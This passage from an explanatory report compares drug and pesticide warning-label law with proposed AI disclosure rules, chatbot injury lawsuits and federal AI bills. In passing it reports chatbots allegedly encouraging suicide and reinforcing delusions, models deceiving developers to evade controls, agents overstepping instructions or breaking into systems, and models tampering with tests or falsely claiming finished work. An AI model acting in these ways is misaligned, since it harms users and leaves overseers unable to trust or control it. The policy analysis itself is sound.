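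PhRMA (2025), the drug industry's main trade group, objected to the Supreme Court that the ruling broke with six years of decisions by other courts. On June 16, 2025, the Court declined to hear the case, which let stand a decision reviving 1,046 cases, as Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025) reports. The patients still have to prove that Merck's warning was inadequate and that Fosamax broke their bones, but Merck can no longer use the 2009 letter to end all the cases at once.

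The appeals court's reading of the letter seems right insofar as the FDA did object to Merck's wording. When Merck proposed "stress fractures" again before the 2011 change, the agency rejected the term because doctors would take it to mean a minor fracture. But the FDA also wrote in the 2009 letter that the literature and reports didn't adequately support Merck's discussion of risk factors for stress fractures. A company reading that could reasonably have wondered what warning the agency would accept, though it could also have asked.

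### The Depo-Provera lawsuits

Women who used Depo-Provera, Pfizer's injectable contraceptive, have sued over meningiomas, tumors in the lining of the brain that are usually benign but may need surgery. A 2024 study in the BMJ found that women who had used the injection for at least a year had about 5.6 times the odds of needing meningioma surgery. The estimate is uncertain because only 9 of the roughly 18,000 women with tumors in the study had used it that long.

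Pfizer had asked the FDA to approve a meningioma warning, and the agency declined. Pfizer called this "a clear preemption case" in its motion to end the lawsuits, quoted in Drugwatch's *Depo-Provera Lawsuits Face Early Hurdle* (2025). Its case appeared stronger than Merck's because Pfizer had at least asked for a warning about the injury at issue in the lawsuits.

Pfizer had applied again in June 2025. Judge M. Casey Rodgers, who oversees the federal cases in Florida, heard arguments on the motion that September and decided to wait for the FDA. The FDA approved the warning on December 12, and she asked both sides for new briefs, according to *Pretrial Order No. 30* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026).

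The FDA's approval of the warning in 2025 helps both sides a little. The women can argue that the agency might have approved a well-supported warning earlier. Pfizer can respond that it asked, the FDA refused, and it can't be blamed for obeying. *Drugmakers Argue Claims In Depo-Provera MDL Are Preempted By Federal Law* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the manufacturers argued they could not have changed the label without the agency's approval. A judge applying the Albrecht test would have to ask what data Pfizer had given the FDA and why the agency refused.

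The parties announced a settlement on June 15, 2026, and Rodgers postponed her decision. According to the court's *Case Management Order No. 12* (2026), the parties estimate that about 80% of the women in the federal cases would be eligible. With 6,289 cases pending, that would leave more than 1,200 outside the settlement. The court canceled the first trial, scheduled for December.

As of August 10, the preemption motion was still undecided, according to the court's *Case Management Order No. 14* (2026). Women had until November 30 to register for the settlement, in which Pfizer admits no fault, and the parties expected payments to begin by early 2027. Rodgers has said she will rule on preemption for women who are ineligible or opt out, but the ruling won't affect those who settle.

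State judges may also have to rule on preemption. In California, the parties in 118 cases have already filed briefs on it. Minnesota's 72 cases have 6,899 plaintiffs, more than the number of federal cases. Two women who used the same contraceptive could therefore get different rulings because they sued in different courts.

### A pesticide case: Monsanto v. Durnell (2026)

The most recent Supreme Court decision on warnings and preemption concerns Monsanto's weed killer Roundup. John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri in 2019 because the label had no cancer warning, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million.

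The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves pesticide labels. It had repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. The EPA reviewed the question again and reached the same conclusion as before, which regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union share.

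Federal pesticide law has an express preemption clause, headed "Uniformity". It bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that this clause blocked Durnell's claim.

#### The majority's reasoning

Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that a state duty to add a cancer warning to Roundup's label was a different and additional requirement. Both sides agreed that a state duty to warn counts as a labeling requirement. He reasoned that after the EPA approves a label, the company must use it until the agency approves or requires a change, and Roundup's approved label had no cancer warning.

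The argument depends on treating the EPA's approval of one product's label as a federal requirement. Kavanaugh relied on the Riegel case, which he called "dispositive". In Riegel, the Court had treated the FDA's approval of a catheter as a federal requirement under a nearly identical clause.

Durnell also had a precedent in his favor, Bates v. Dow Agrosciences (2005), in which farmers claimed that a pesticide had damaged their peanut crops despite the promises on its label. The Court ruled that the EPA's approval of the label did not by itself bar their lawsuit. Kavanaugh distinguished the case because the EPA had not reviewed whether the pesticide worked. The EPA does review safety, so its approval of a label reflects a judgment about which safety warnings are necessary.

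Durnell also argued that Missouri law added no new requirement. Federal law already makes it illegal to sell a "misbranded" pesticide, which includes one whose label lacks a warning necessary to protect health. Missouri also requires an adequate warning, so he considered the two requirements parallel. Kavanaugh replied that comparing the laws at such a general level would make the clause meaningless, because almost any failure-to-warn claim could avoid preemption and juries in different states could require different labels.

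Kavanaugh pointed out that after the EPA approves a label, companies must report new information on harmful effects, and the agency can demand more data, order a new warning or cancel a product's registration. The EPA must also review each registration every 15 years. Anyone may ask it to act, and go to court if it refuses.

Thomas joined the opinion but wrote separately to question whether an agency's decision, rather than an act of Congress, can preempt state law at all. If the Court adopted that view, it could weaken the preemptive effect of the FDA's decisions.

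#### The dissent

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. In her view, the requirement was the ban on misbranding, and the EPA's approval was only evidence that a label complied with it. She relied on a provision of the pesticide law under which registration is no defense to an offense. A label can therefore have the EPA's approval and still lack a necessary warning.

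She gave an example, involving Monsanto itself, of the EPA penalizing a company over a label the agency had approved. In 1999, the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn that the product could leak. The agency later found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. Kavanaugh had written that such action was highly doubtful, and the government's lawyer had told the Court that the EPA doesn't take it.

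Jackson also argued that the majority's reading makes the outcome of Bates hard to explain. In that case, the Court sent the farmers' failure-to-warn claim back so that lower courts could compare the state duty with the federal one. That comparison would have been unnecessary if approval of the label had already settled the matter.

Her reading would still have given the clause some effect. EPA regulations require the word "CAUTION" on pesticides that cause moderate skin irritation, so a state could not demand "WARNING" instead. But the regulations don't set specific wording for cancer risks, so she thought a jury could still decide claims about cancer warnings. The majority disagreed with her reading of the regulations.

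The majority has trouble explaining how an approved label can be both legally required and illegal. Under Jackson's reading, though, a company could owe damages for failing to use a label that the EPA had not allowed it to use. The majority's reading fits the heading "Uniformity" better, but it leaves people like Durnell without compensation for a missing warning even if the EPA later changes its position.

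The decision did not end every Roundup case. The Court had already said in *Bates* that the clause doesn't cover claims that a pesticide was badly designed or carelessly tested, because those claims aren't about labels. In November 2026, a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement in which Bayer, Monsanto's owner, will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Court approves $7.25B settlement with Bayer* (2026).

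#### Why prescription drugs are different

The decision does not give drug companies the same protection, because prescription drug law has no clause like the one for pesticides. When Congress strengthened drug regulation in 1962, it kept state law in force except where that law directly conflicted with the new rules.

The difference matters even when a company could have changed its label on its own. Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that Durnell's claim would fail even if Monsanto had been free to add a cancer warning, because the EPA had not required one. In a drug case, that freedom is usually what lets the patient sue. The table compares the rules.

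| Product | Preemption clause | What usually decides a failure-to-warn case |
|---|---|---|
| Brand-name prescription drug | None | Whether the company could have added the warning, or the FDA would have refused it |
| Generic prescription drug | None | The company can't change its label alone, so the claim usually fails |
| Device with premarket approval | Yes | Whether the patient's claim demands more than the FDA did |
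| Pesticide | Yes | Whether the claim demands a safety warning that the EPA did not require |

At the Supreme Court hearing, Durnell's lawyer said that the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). He argued that people should not have less protection from pesticides than from drugs, because pesticides get a lighter review. Oddly, people now do have less protection from pesticides, because the Court was interpreting what Congress wrote for each product rather than judging which regulator is more rigorous.

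Kavanaugh noted that several other laws have similar clauses. One is the law on over-the-counter drugs, but Congress also specified in that law that the clause does not affect product liability lawsuits. A patient injured by an over-the-counter painkiller should therefore be in a better position to sue than Durnell was.

### Should approval of a label block lawsuits?

Supporters of preemption argue that labels should come from experts who consider everyone a product might affect. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2025), a free-market legal group that supported Merck, objected to letting "twelve laypeople" substitute their judgment for the FDA's.

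Suppose, for example, that a drug prevents 2,000 strokes a year and causes 50 cases of liver failure. A jury meets one of the 50 patients with liver failure, but none of the 2,000 people who avoided a stroke. If its verdict leads to a warning that scares a tenth of patients off the drug, there will be 5 fewer cases of liver failure and 200 more strokes each year. The company's lawyers can explain the drug's benefits to the jury, but it is hard for them to be as persuasive as an injured person in the courtroom.

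Lawsuits also encourage overlong labels. A company that sells one product nationwide needs one label, so if a jury in Missouri finds a warning too weak and a jury in Ohio finds it adequate, the company will probably strengthen the warning in every state.

Opponents of preemption reply that the FDA can't monitor every drug closely. In the Wyeth decision, Stevens noted that the agency had limited resources to monitor about 11,000 drugs, while companies had better access to information about their own products, especially after release. Lawsuits can uncover risks the agency missed and give companies a reason to report them promptly. Jackson made the same argument about pesticides. Lawsuits also compensate people already injured, which the FDA cannot do.

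The facts of the Fosamax dispute partly support both Merck and the patients. The FDA considered a fracture warning in 2009, and Merck can fairly say that it asked for one. But the agency ordered a warning soon afterwards, so the patients were right that the label needed one. A jury that blamed Merck for the delay might have been wrong to do so, even if it was right about the risk.

The case for preemption is strongest when an expert agency has examined the risk. Kavanaugh gave this reason for treating claims about pesticides' safety differently from claims about whether they work. The Albrecht test makes sense as a compromise for the same reason, since it protects a company only if the company gave the FDA the relevant information and the agency refused the warning. Companies could propose clumsy warnings in the hope of a refusal, but the appeals court's demand for a clear refusal makes that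 less likely to work.

AI developers have no comparable defense for the wording of their system cards, because no agency reviews it. Congress could create such a defense by copying the Albrecht test. A developer would then be safe from a lawsuit over a missing warning only if it had shown a regulator all its relevant test results and incident reports, and the regulator had told it to leave the warning out.

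## Bills and lawsuits over AI disclosure

Because no US agency approves system cards, an AI developer sued for failure to warn can't argue that a regulator kept it from changing the wording. It could add a paragraph to the card or a warning to its chat window at any time. Families who blame chatbots for deaths and delusions are suing developers, partly over missing warnings. Some members of Congress want to shield developers from certain lawsuits in return for disclosure, while others want to expand developers' liability.

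### Failure-to-warn suits against chatbot companies

To win a failure-to-warn case, a plaintiff generally has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company usually has to warn only the doctor, who decides whether the patient should take the drug. A court therefore asks what the doctor would have done with a better warning. A teenager can open ChatGPT without anyone's approval, so the court has to ask what the teenager, or a parent who may not have known about the conversations, would have done.

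An important early ruling came in a Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, spent months talking to fictional characters on the company's app, Character.AI, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the failure-to-warn claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

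At this point in a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway didn't decide whether Character Technologies should have warned anyone or whether a warning would have saved the boy. In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, so no court will decide those questions in her case. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

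OpenAI faces a larger group of cases in California, some of which the state courts have consolidated. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed misuse. It said that its terms bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

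Under the misuse defense, a chatbot's terms of use work a little like the indications on a drug label, except that the developer alone decides what the terms say. The FDA can require a drug label to include a warning about a common unapproved use, but no agency can require a similar warning when teenagers ignore a chatbot's terms. Product liability law partly makes up for this, because a company is generally responsible for misuse it could have foreseen.

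Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three by users who alleged that ChatGPT had harmed their mental health. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on October 16, 2026. The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for the death of a 15-year-old and for harm to users' mental health.

The parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued OpenAI in October, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. The approved labels for such drugs generally warn that stopping them can cause seizures. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT's advice on stopping the drug came without an approved warning of this kind.

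Some of the suits involve violence against other people. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. His estate filed a separate federal suit the same month. A North Carolina case described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fueled a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him.

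These accounts of what ChatGPT did all come from the plaintiffs. Even if they are accurate, failure to warn may be hard to win on in the cases about delusions. Soelberg might not have believed a warning about a chatbot he trusted, and his mother might never have seen one. To deal with a similar problem, antidepressant labels include an instruction for doctors to have families watch the patient closely. A developer often doesn't know who a user's family is, so a claim that the chatbot was badly designed may suit these cases better.

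California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has also required a warning since January 2026. Operators must tell users that these chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and people injured by a violation can sue. The warning doesn't name the harm or give its rate, so a parent learns much less from it than from the boxed warning on antidepressants.

Developers' own measurements could help plaintiffs prove that a company knew about a risk. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-5.4 encouraged harmful emotional dependence more often than GPT-5.2 did, and someone harmed after OpenAI had those figures could use them in court. A developer that never measured the risk would have no such figures, although a jury could still decide that it should have known. The FDA can order a drug company to study a suspected risk, but an AI developer's lawyers may well advise against studying one. One answer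 is to give developers legal protection in return for disclosure.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (S. 2081; U.S. Congress, 2025) on June 12, 2025. The bill covers AI products that "learned professionals", such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use in their work for clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors if it published certain documents and kept them current.

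Senator Cynthia Lummis said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) that her AI bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals are ultimately responsible for their advice. The table compares the bill's main terms with the rules for prescription drugs.

| Subject | RISE Act | Prescription drugs |
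|---|---|---|
| Who approves the document | Nobody | The FDA |
| Standard for its contents | Industry standards, and at least the rigor of "industry peers" | Federal rules on each section and the evidence it needs |
| New risk | Update within 30 days of discovering a "new and material failure mode" | Add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal link |
| New version | Update within 30 days of deployment | Get FDA approval before selling a drug with a major change |
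| Fault needed for liability | Recklessness or willful misconduct, if the developer meets the conditions | Negligence is usually enough |
| State lawsuits | The developer's immunity overrides them | They can go ahead unless the company couldn't have added the warning |

#### Who bears the loss

Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to summarize a patient's records. The tool leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient nearly dies. The patient could sue the doctor for malpractice, but not the developer if it had met the bill's conditions. If a careful doctor would have missed the omission too, the doctor wasn't negligent, and the patient might recover no damages from anyone.

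The RISE Act resembles the learned intermediary rule, since both rely on a professional to read the warnings and protect the client. But under the drug rule, the patient can still sue the company for giving the doctor an inadequate warning. The RISE Act's immunity also extends beyond warnings. The bill defines an error to include failing at a task that the product "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing", so a developer could be immune when its product can't do what it appears to offer, unless the developer committed fraud or knowingly misrepresented the product.

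#### The model card

Before deploying the product, the developer must publish a model card that describes the training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". The bill doesn't specify which peers. If a judge used the industry average, the standard would be low, based on the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If the judge used the best card in the industry, few developers would qualify for immunity.

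The definition does not require a comparison group or the number of test runs behind a rate, and it sets no limit on length. The bill partly makes up for this by separately requiring developers to give professionals "clear and conspicuous documentation" of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate domains of use. A hospital would probably find this documentation more useful than the card.

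No agency receives either document, checks it against the developer's test results, or approves it. The first official to examine a card might be a judge deciding, after someone has been injured, whether the developer qualifies for immunity. The patient's lawyers would argue that the card was less rigorous than other companies' cards, or that the documentation left out a known fault. The dispute would closely resemble a failure-to-warn case, and the developer couldn't be sure of its immunity until it had won.

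#### The model specification

The second document the developer must publish, the model specification, has no close equivalent on a drug label. It includes the system prompt, any constitution or similar guide used in training, and the instructions given to people who rate the model's answers. Researchers would learn a lot from it, such as whether a company had told its raters to reward flattery. But it describes how the developer wants the model to behave, so readers would still need test results to find out how often the model behaves that way.

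Developers could redact trade secrets from the specification only if the secrets were unrelated to safety and the developer justified the redaction in writing at the time. This is stricter than an ordinary trade-secret exemption, but the bill again gives nobody the job of checking whether a redaction is justified.

#### Updates and exceptions

The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that occurs after the deadline because of the missing update.

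For example, a developer discovers on March 1 that its tool sometimes gives doctors an adult dose for a child, and it has until March 31 to publish an update. If a child gets an overdose on March 20, the developer may still be immune, even though it has known of the fault for almost three weeks and could have warned doctors in an hour. If it did nothing in that time, however, it might lose immunity for recklessness, which has no grace period. If the overdose happens on April 10 and the developer still hasn't published an update, the parents can sue, but they have to show that the update would have prevented the overdose.

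The deadline runs from the date the developer "discovers" the fault. Failure-to-warn law usually also covers risks a company should have discovered, so this clause gives developers less reason to look for faults. Thirty days is also a long time in this industry. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-5 releases, roughly one every ten weeks, each model's card could be out of date for nearly half the time that model is the newest.

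The update clause also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the documentation described in subsection (a)(1), but the guidance for professionals is in (a)(2). A developer could argue that it never has to update the guidance, which is the part doctors are most likely to read.

#### Preemption and status

The bill's immunity expressly covers claims under state law. A developer that met the bill's conditions would be immune, and a judge wouldn't have to ask whether the developer could have added a warning, as in Wyeth, or whether a regulator had approved the card, as in Durnell. State claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside professional use could still go ahead.

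The RISE Act wouldn't affect claims by teenagers or their parents, because no professional was using ChatGPT on their behalf. It would matter most for products like hospital software, for which the government has just ended the model card requirement.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. It was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses, and someone would have to introduce it again.

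### The administration's review of unreleased models

The federal government does examine some models before release. President Trump set up the review on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order describes three steps:

1. Agencies test a model's hacking ability with a classified set of benchmarks.
2. If the ability is high enough, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model".
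3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, participation is voluntary, and nothing in this part of it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

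In practice, the review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing. Outsiders can't easily tell how the review works. The administration finished its testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but still had not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October.

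SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made voluntary commitments to a White House task force on AI, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety-monitoring teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. They are to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

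Neither the order nor these commitments include a step for approving system cards. The unpublished framework could include one, but that would be surprising in a program about hacking. The review also measures mostly capabilities, while a side-effect label would need to cover propensities.

A developer would therefore have trouble using the review as a defense in a failure-to-warn case. In the Albrecht case, the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only through powers Congress has given it, and a voluntary review probably doesn't qualify. There might be a narrow exception if the government gave a developer classified test results, because the developer could argue that federal law prevented it from publishing a warning based on them. That argument would not excuse the developer from warning about what its own tests had found, and it would be irrelevant to most current lawsuits,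 which concern mental health.

### Federal proposals on state AI laws

During 2026, the main proposals in Congress moved from blocking state AI laws toward leaving the stronger ones in place.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption had already drawn significant opposition.

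*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, compared the draft with the California and New York laws on advanced models, which the draft might have displaced. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader because nobody had to be hurt, but narrower because it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, after narrowing its preemption of state laws in response to feedback, according to Capitol Releases. The bill would still set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risks, to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte). The House referred it to committee on July 23 (*FRONTIER Act*, LegiScan,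 2026).

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws. They had not published its text.

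A coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16 (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They wrote that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

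By early December, the leading proposals were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows how they differ.

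| Bill | Who tests the models | Main federal control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

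The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might have included OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. It is the only one of the three with bipartisan sponsors, since Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Like the RISE Act, the bills already introduced will lapse in January unless they pass first.

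### What the FRONTIER Act would put on paper

The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require extensive disclosure without creating an approved label. Under the July text, a developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended use, any general restrictions on it, the results of each assessment of catastrophic risk, and how much the developer used outside assessors.

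Like a drug label, the bill covers intended use and restrictions, but it has no general section for side effects. It sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as California's law, and the harm has to come from a single incident. That definition would exclude a model that made thousands of users more delusional, one at a time, and a model that often claimed to have finished work it hadn't done.

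The developer would write the report, which would not need government approval. But the bill would prohibit a developer from knowingly making "an inaccurate statement about, or convey[ing] a false impression regarding" any required subject, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty would be up to $1 million for each violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a misleading report left online for 30 days could cost the developer up to $30 million. Developers could redact trade secrets and security information, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

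These improve on the RISE Act because an official could compare the public report with the full one before anyone is hurt. But the rule punishes false statements, and a developer that had never tested for a fault could leave it out without saying anything false.

The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures were adequate, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy. Under the bill, the measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA judges drugs in a similar way, but the verifier would not approve the wording of the transparency report as the FDA does with drug labels.

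The bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim who was seriously injured, or the family of someone killed, could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, not for carelessness, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations might assess models without some protection, but this much would leave them little reason to fear a lawsuit if they did the job badly.

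### Would Wyeth or Durnell govern AI lawsuits?

A developer would have something like an approved label only if an agency reviewed what the developer tells users about a model's risks and could refuse the wording. The RISE Act involves no agency, and under the July FRONTIER Act an agency receives the report but doesn't approve it. MONITOR comes closest because it requires approval before release, but approving a model is different from approving its system card. The FDA approves a drug and its label together, and a regulator under MONITOR could do the same by making the system card part of the license. The government could also use the SAFE AI Act's power to block models to demand better disclosure, but that power is mainly meant to make models safer.

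Whether approval would then block lawsuits depends on the rest of the law, most importantly on whether it has a preemption clause, as in Durnell, or doesn't, as in Wyeth.

Suppose a regulator approves a chatbot and its card in March. The card gives the average rate at which the chatbot reinforces delusions, 5 in 100,000 replies. In June, the developer discovers that the rate is 8% of replies when a user has just expressed a delusion, but it doesn't update the card. In September, such a user is harmed. Under a law like the one in Wyeth, the user could sue if the developer could have updated the card on its own. Under a law like the one in Durnell, the suit would probably fail even if the developer could have done that, because the regulator had not required the extra warning.

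The three December bills are closer to *Wyeth* because they leave stronger state laws in place, but this wouldn't protect every lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal law preserved injury suits in general, but the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal safety rule. A developer could make a similar argument if a regulator had refused to let it add the warning. That argument would be weaker under the SAFE AI Act, since Congress would have chosen to expand developers' liability.

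The Senate draft from September could lead to a result like *Durnell* because it combined federal power over releases with an override of state AI laws. Much would depend on the override's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a man sue over a boat motor without a propeller guard. Federal law barred any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules, but the Court decided that those words did not cover injury suits under judge-made law. A clause barring different "requirements", as in the pesticide and device laws, would give developers much more protection. The three-year bar in the June draft raises the same problem, and a judge would also have to decide whether a missing warning in a chat window has anything to do with AI "development".

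Even with a strong preemption clause, what the regulator had reviewed could matter, as it did for the farmers in *Bates*. Most current federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks. If a regulator had tested a model for help with biological weapons but not for how it responds to a suicidal teenager, the teenager's parents could argue that the government had made no decision about the warning they wanted.

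## Arguments that the comparison fails, and the replies

Even if Congress told a regulator to approve system cards, the regulator would need side-effect rates that apply to the model people use. A drug label can give such rates because the drug has a defined use, a standard dose and a fixed chemical makeup. A doctor usually chooses it for the patient, and the FDA checks the company's data. None of this is true of a general-purpose model. But drug regulators have dealt with milder versions of most of these problems, and some of their solutions would work for AI.

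### No indication and no dose

A drug's indication determines which patients a company enrolls in its trials, and the dose determines how much they take. The side-effect rates from those trials therefore describe a particular group of people using the drug in a particular way. A general-purpose model has no such group, because people use the same model to plan dinners and to run servers. The average rate of a behavior across all uses depends as much on what they ask for as on the model.

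The table shows this with invented numbers for one model and two customers.

| Setting | Runs in which the model ignores an instruction | Share of a school's runs | Share of a software company's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | 0.01% | 90% | 10% |
| Coding agent that can edit files | 0.5% | 9% | 30% |
| Agent with passwords and internet access | 4% | 1% | 60% |

Multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives about 0.09% for the school and 2.55% for the software company. Both use the same model, but the software company's average rate is 27 times the school's.

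One reply is to publish the rows and let customers calculate their own averages. Labels for drugs with several indications often do something similar, reporting side effects separately for each indication. A single side-effect rate for all methotrexate patients, for example, would be useless to both those with cancer and those with rheumatoid arthritis, because the two groups take very different doses.

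The closest thing to a dose is probably how much a model is allowed to do, including its permissions and the length of its tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its instructions at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance that it oversteps at least once is about 1% in a 10-step task and 39% in a 500-step task. A developer could truthfully publish a rate of 0.1% per step, but a customer with long tasks would badly underestimate the risk from that figure.

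Reporting by task, tools and permissions requires many test runs, however. With 20 kinds of task, 5 sets of tools and 4 levels of permission, there are 400 combinations. By the rule of three, a developer would need 3,000 clean runs of each to rule out a rate above 0.1%, or 1.2 million runs. That is practical for short chats but not for agents that work for hours. The developer would have to test only the combinations that are most common or could do the most damage, and mark the others "not tested".

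Blanks in a table of rates would be useful, because a customer who found one would learn that nobody has established the product's safety for that use. Some drug labels carry the same warning about unapproved uses. The lack of an indication is a good argument against a single headline rate, but a much weaker one against a table of rates.

### A product that keeps changing

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard University examine whether drug regulation could work for advanced AI. They explain that the FDA regulates a molecule, and can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same one. But an AI model can change after it leaves the developer. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on the customer's own data) or build it into software that lets it use new tools, and either can change how risky the model is. Incident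 reports about two modified copies may therefore be about two different products.

Developers also replace their models every few months. Generic drugs offer one precedent for carrying a label over to a new product, since they use the original drug's label. A generic company shows that its pill delivers about the same amount of the active ingredient to the blood, rather than repeating the safety trials. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average blood levels must normally fall between 80% and 125%.

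A developer could use a similar test to decide whether a new version may keep the old version's rates. Suppose the regulator will accept a difference of up to half a percentage point, in either direction, in how often the two versions tamper with tests. The developer runs each version 10,000 times and finds that the old one tampers in 2.0% of runs and the new one in 2.1%. The 90% interval for the difference is about −0.2 to 0.4 points, which is within the limit, so the new version passes. With only 1,000 runs each, the same rates would give an interval of about −0.9 to 1.1 points, and the developer would have to keep testing.

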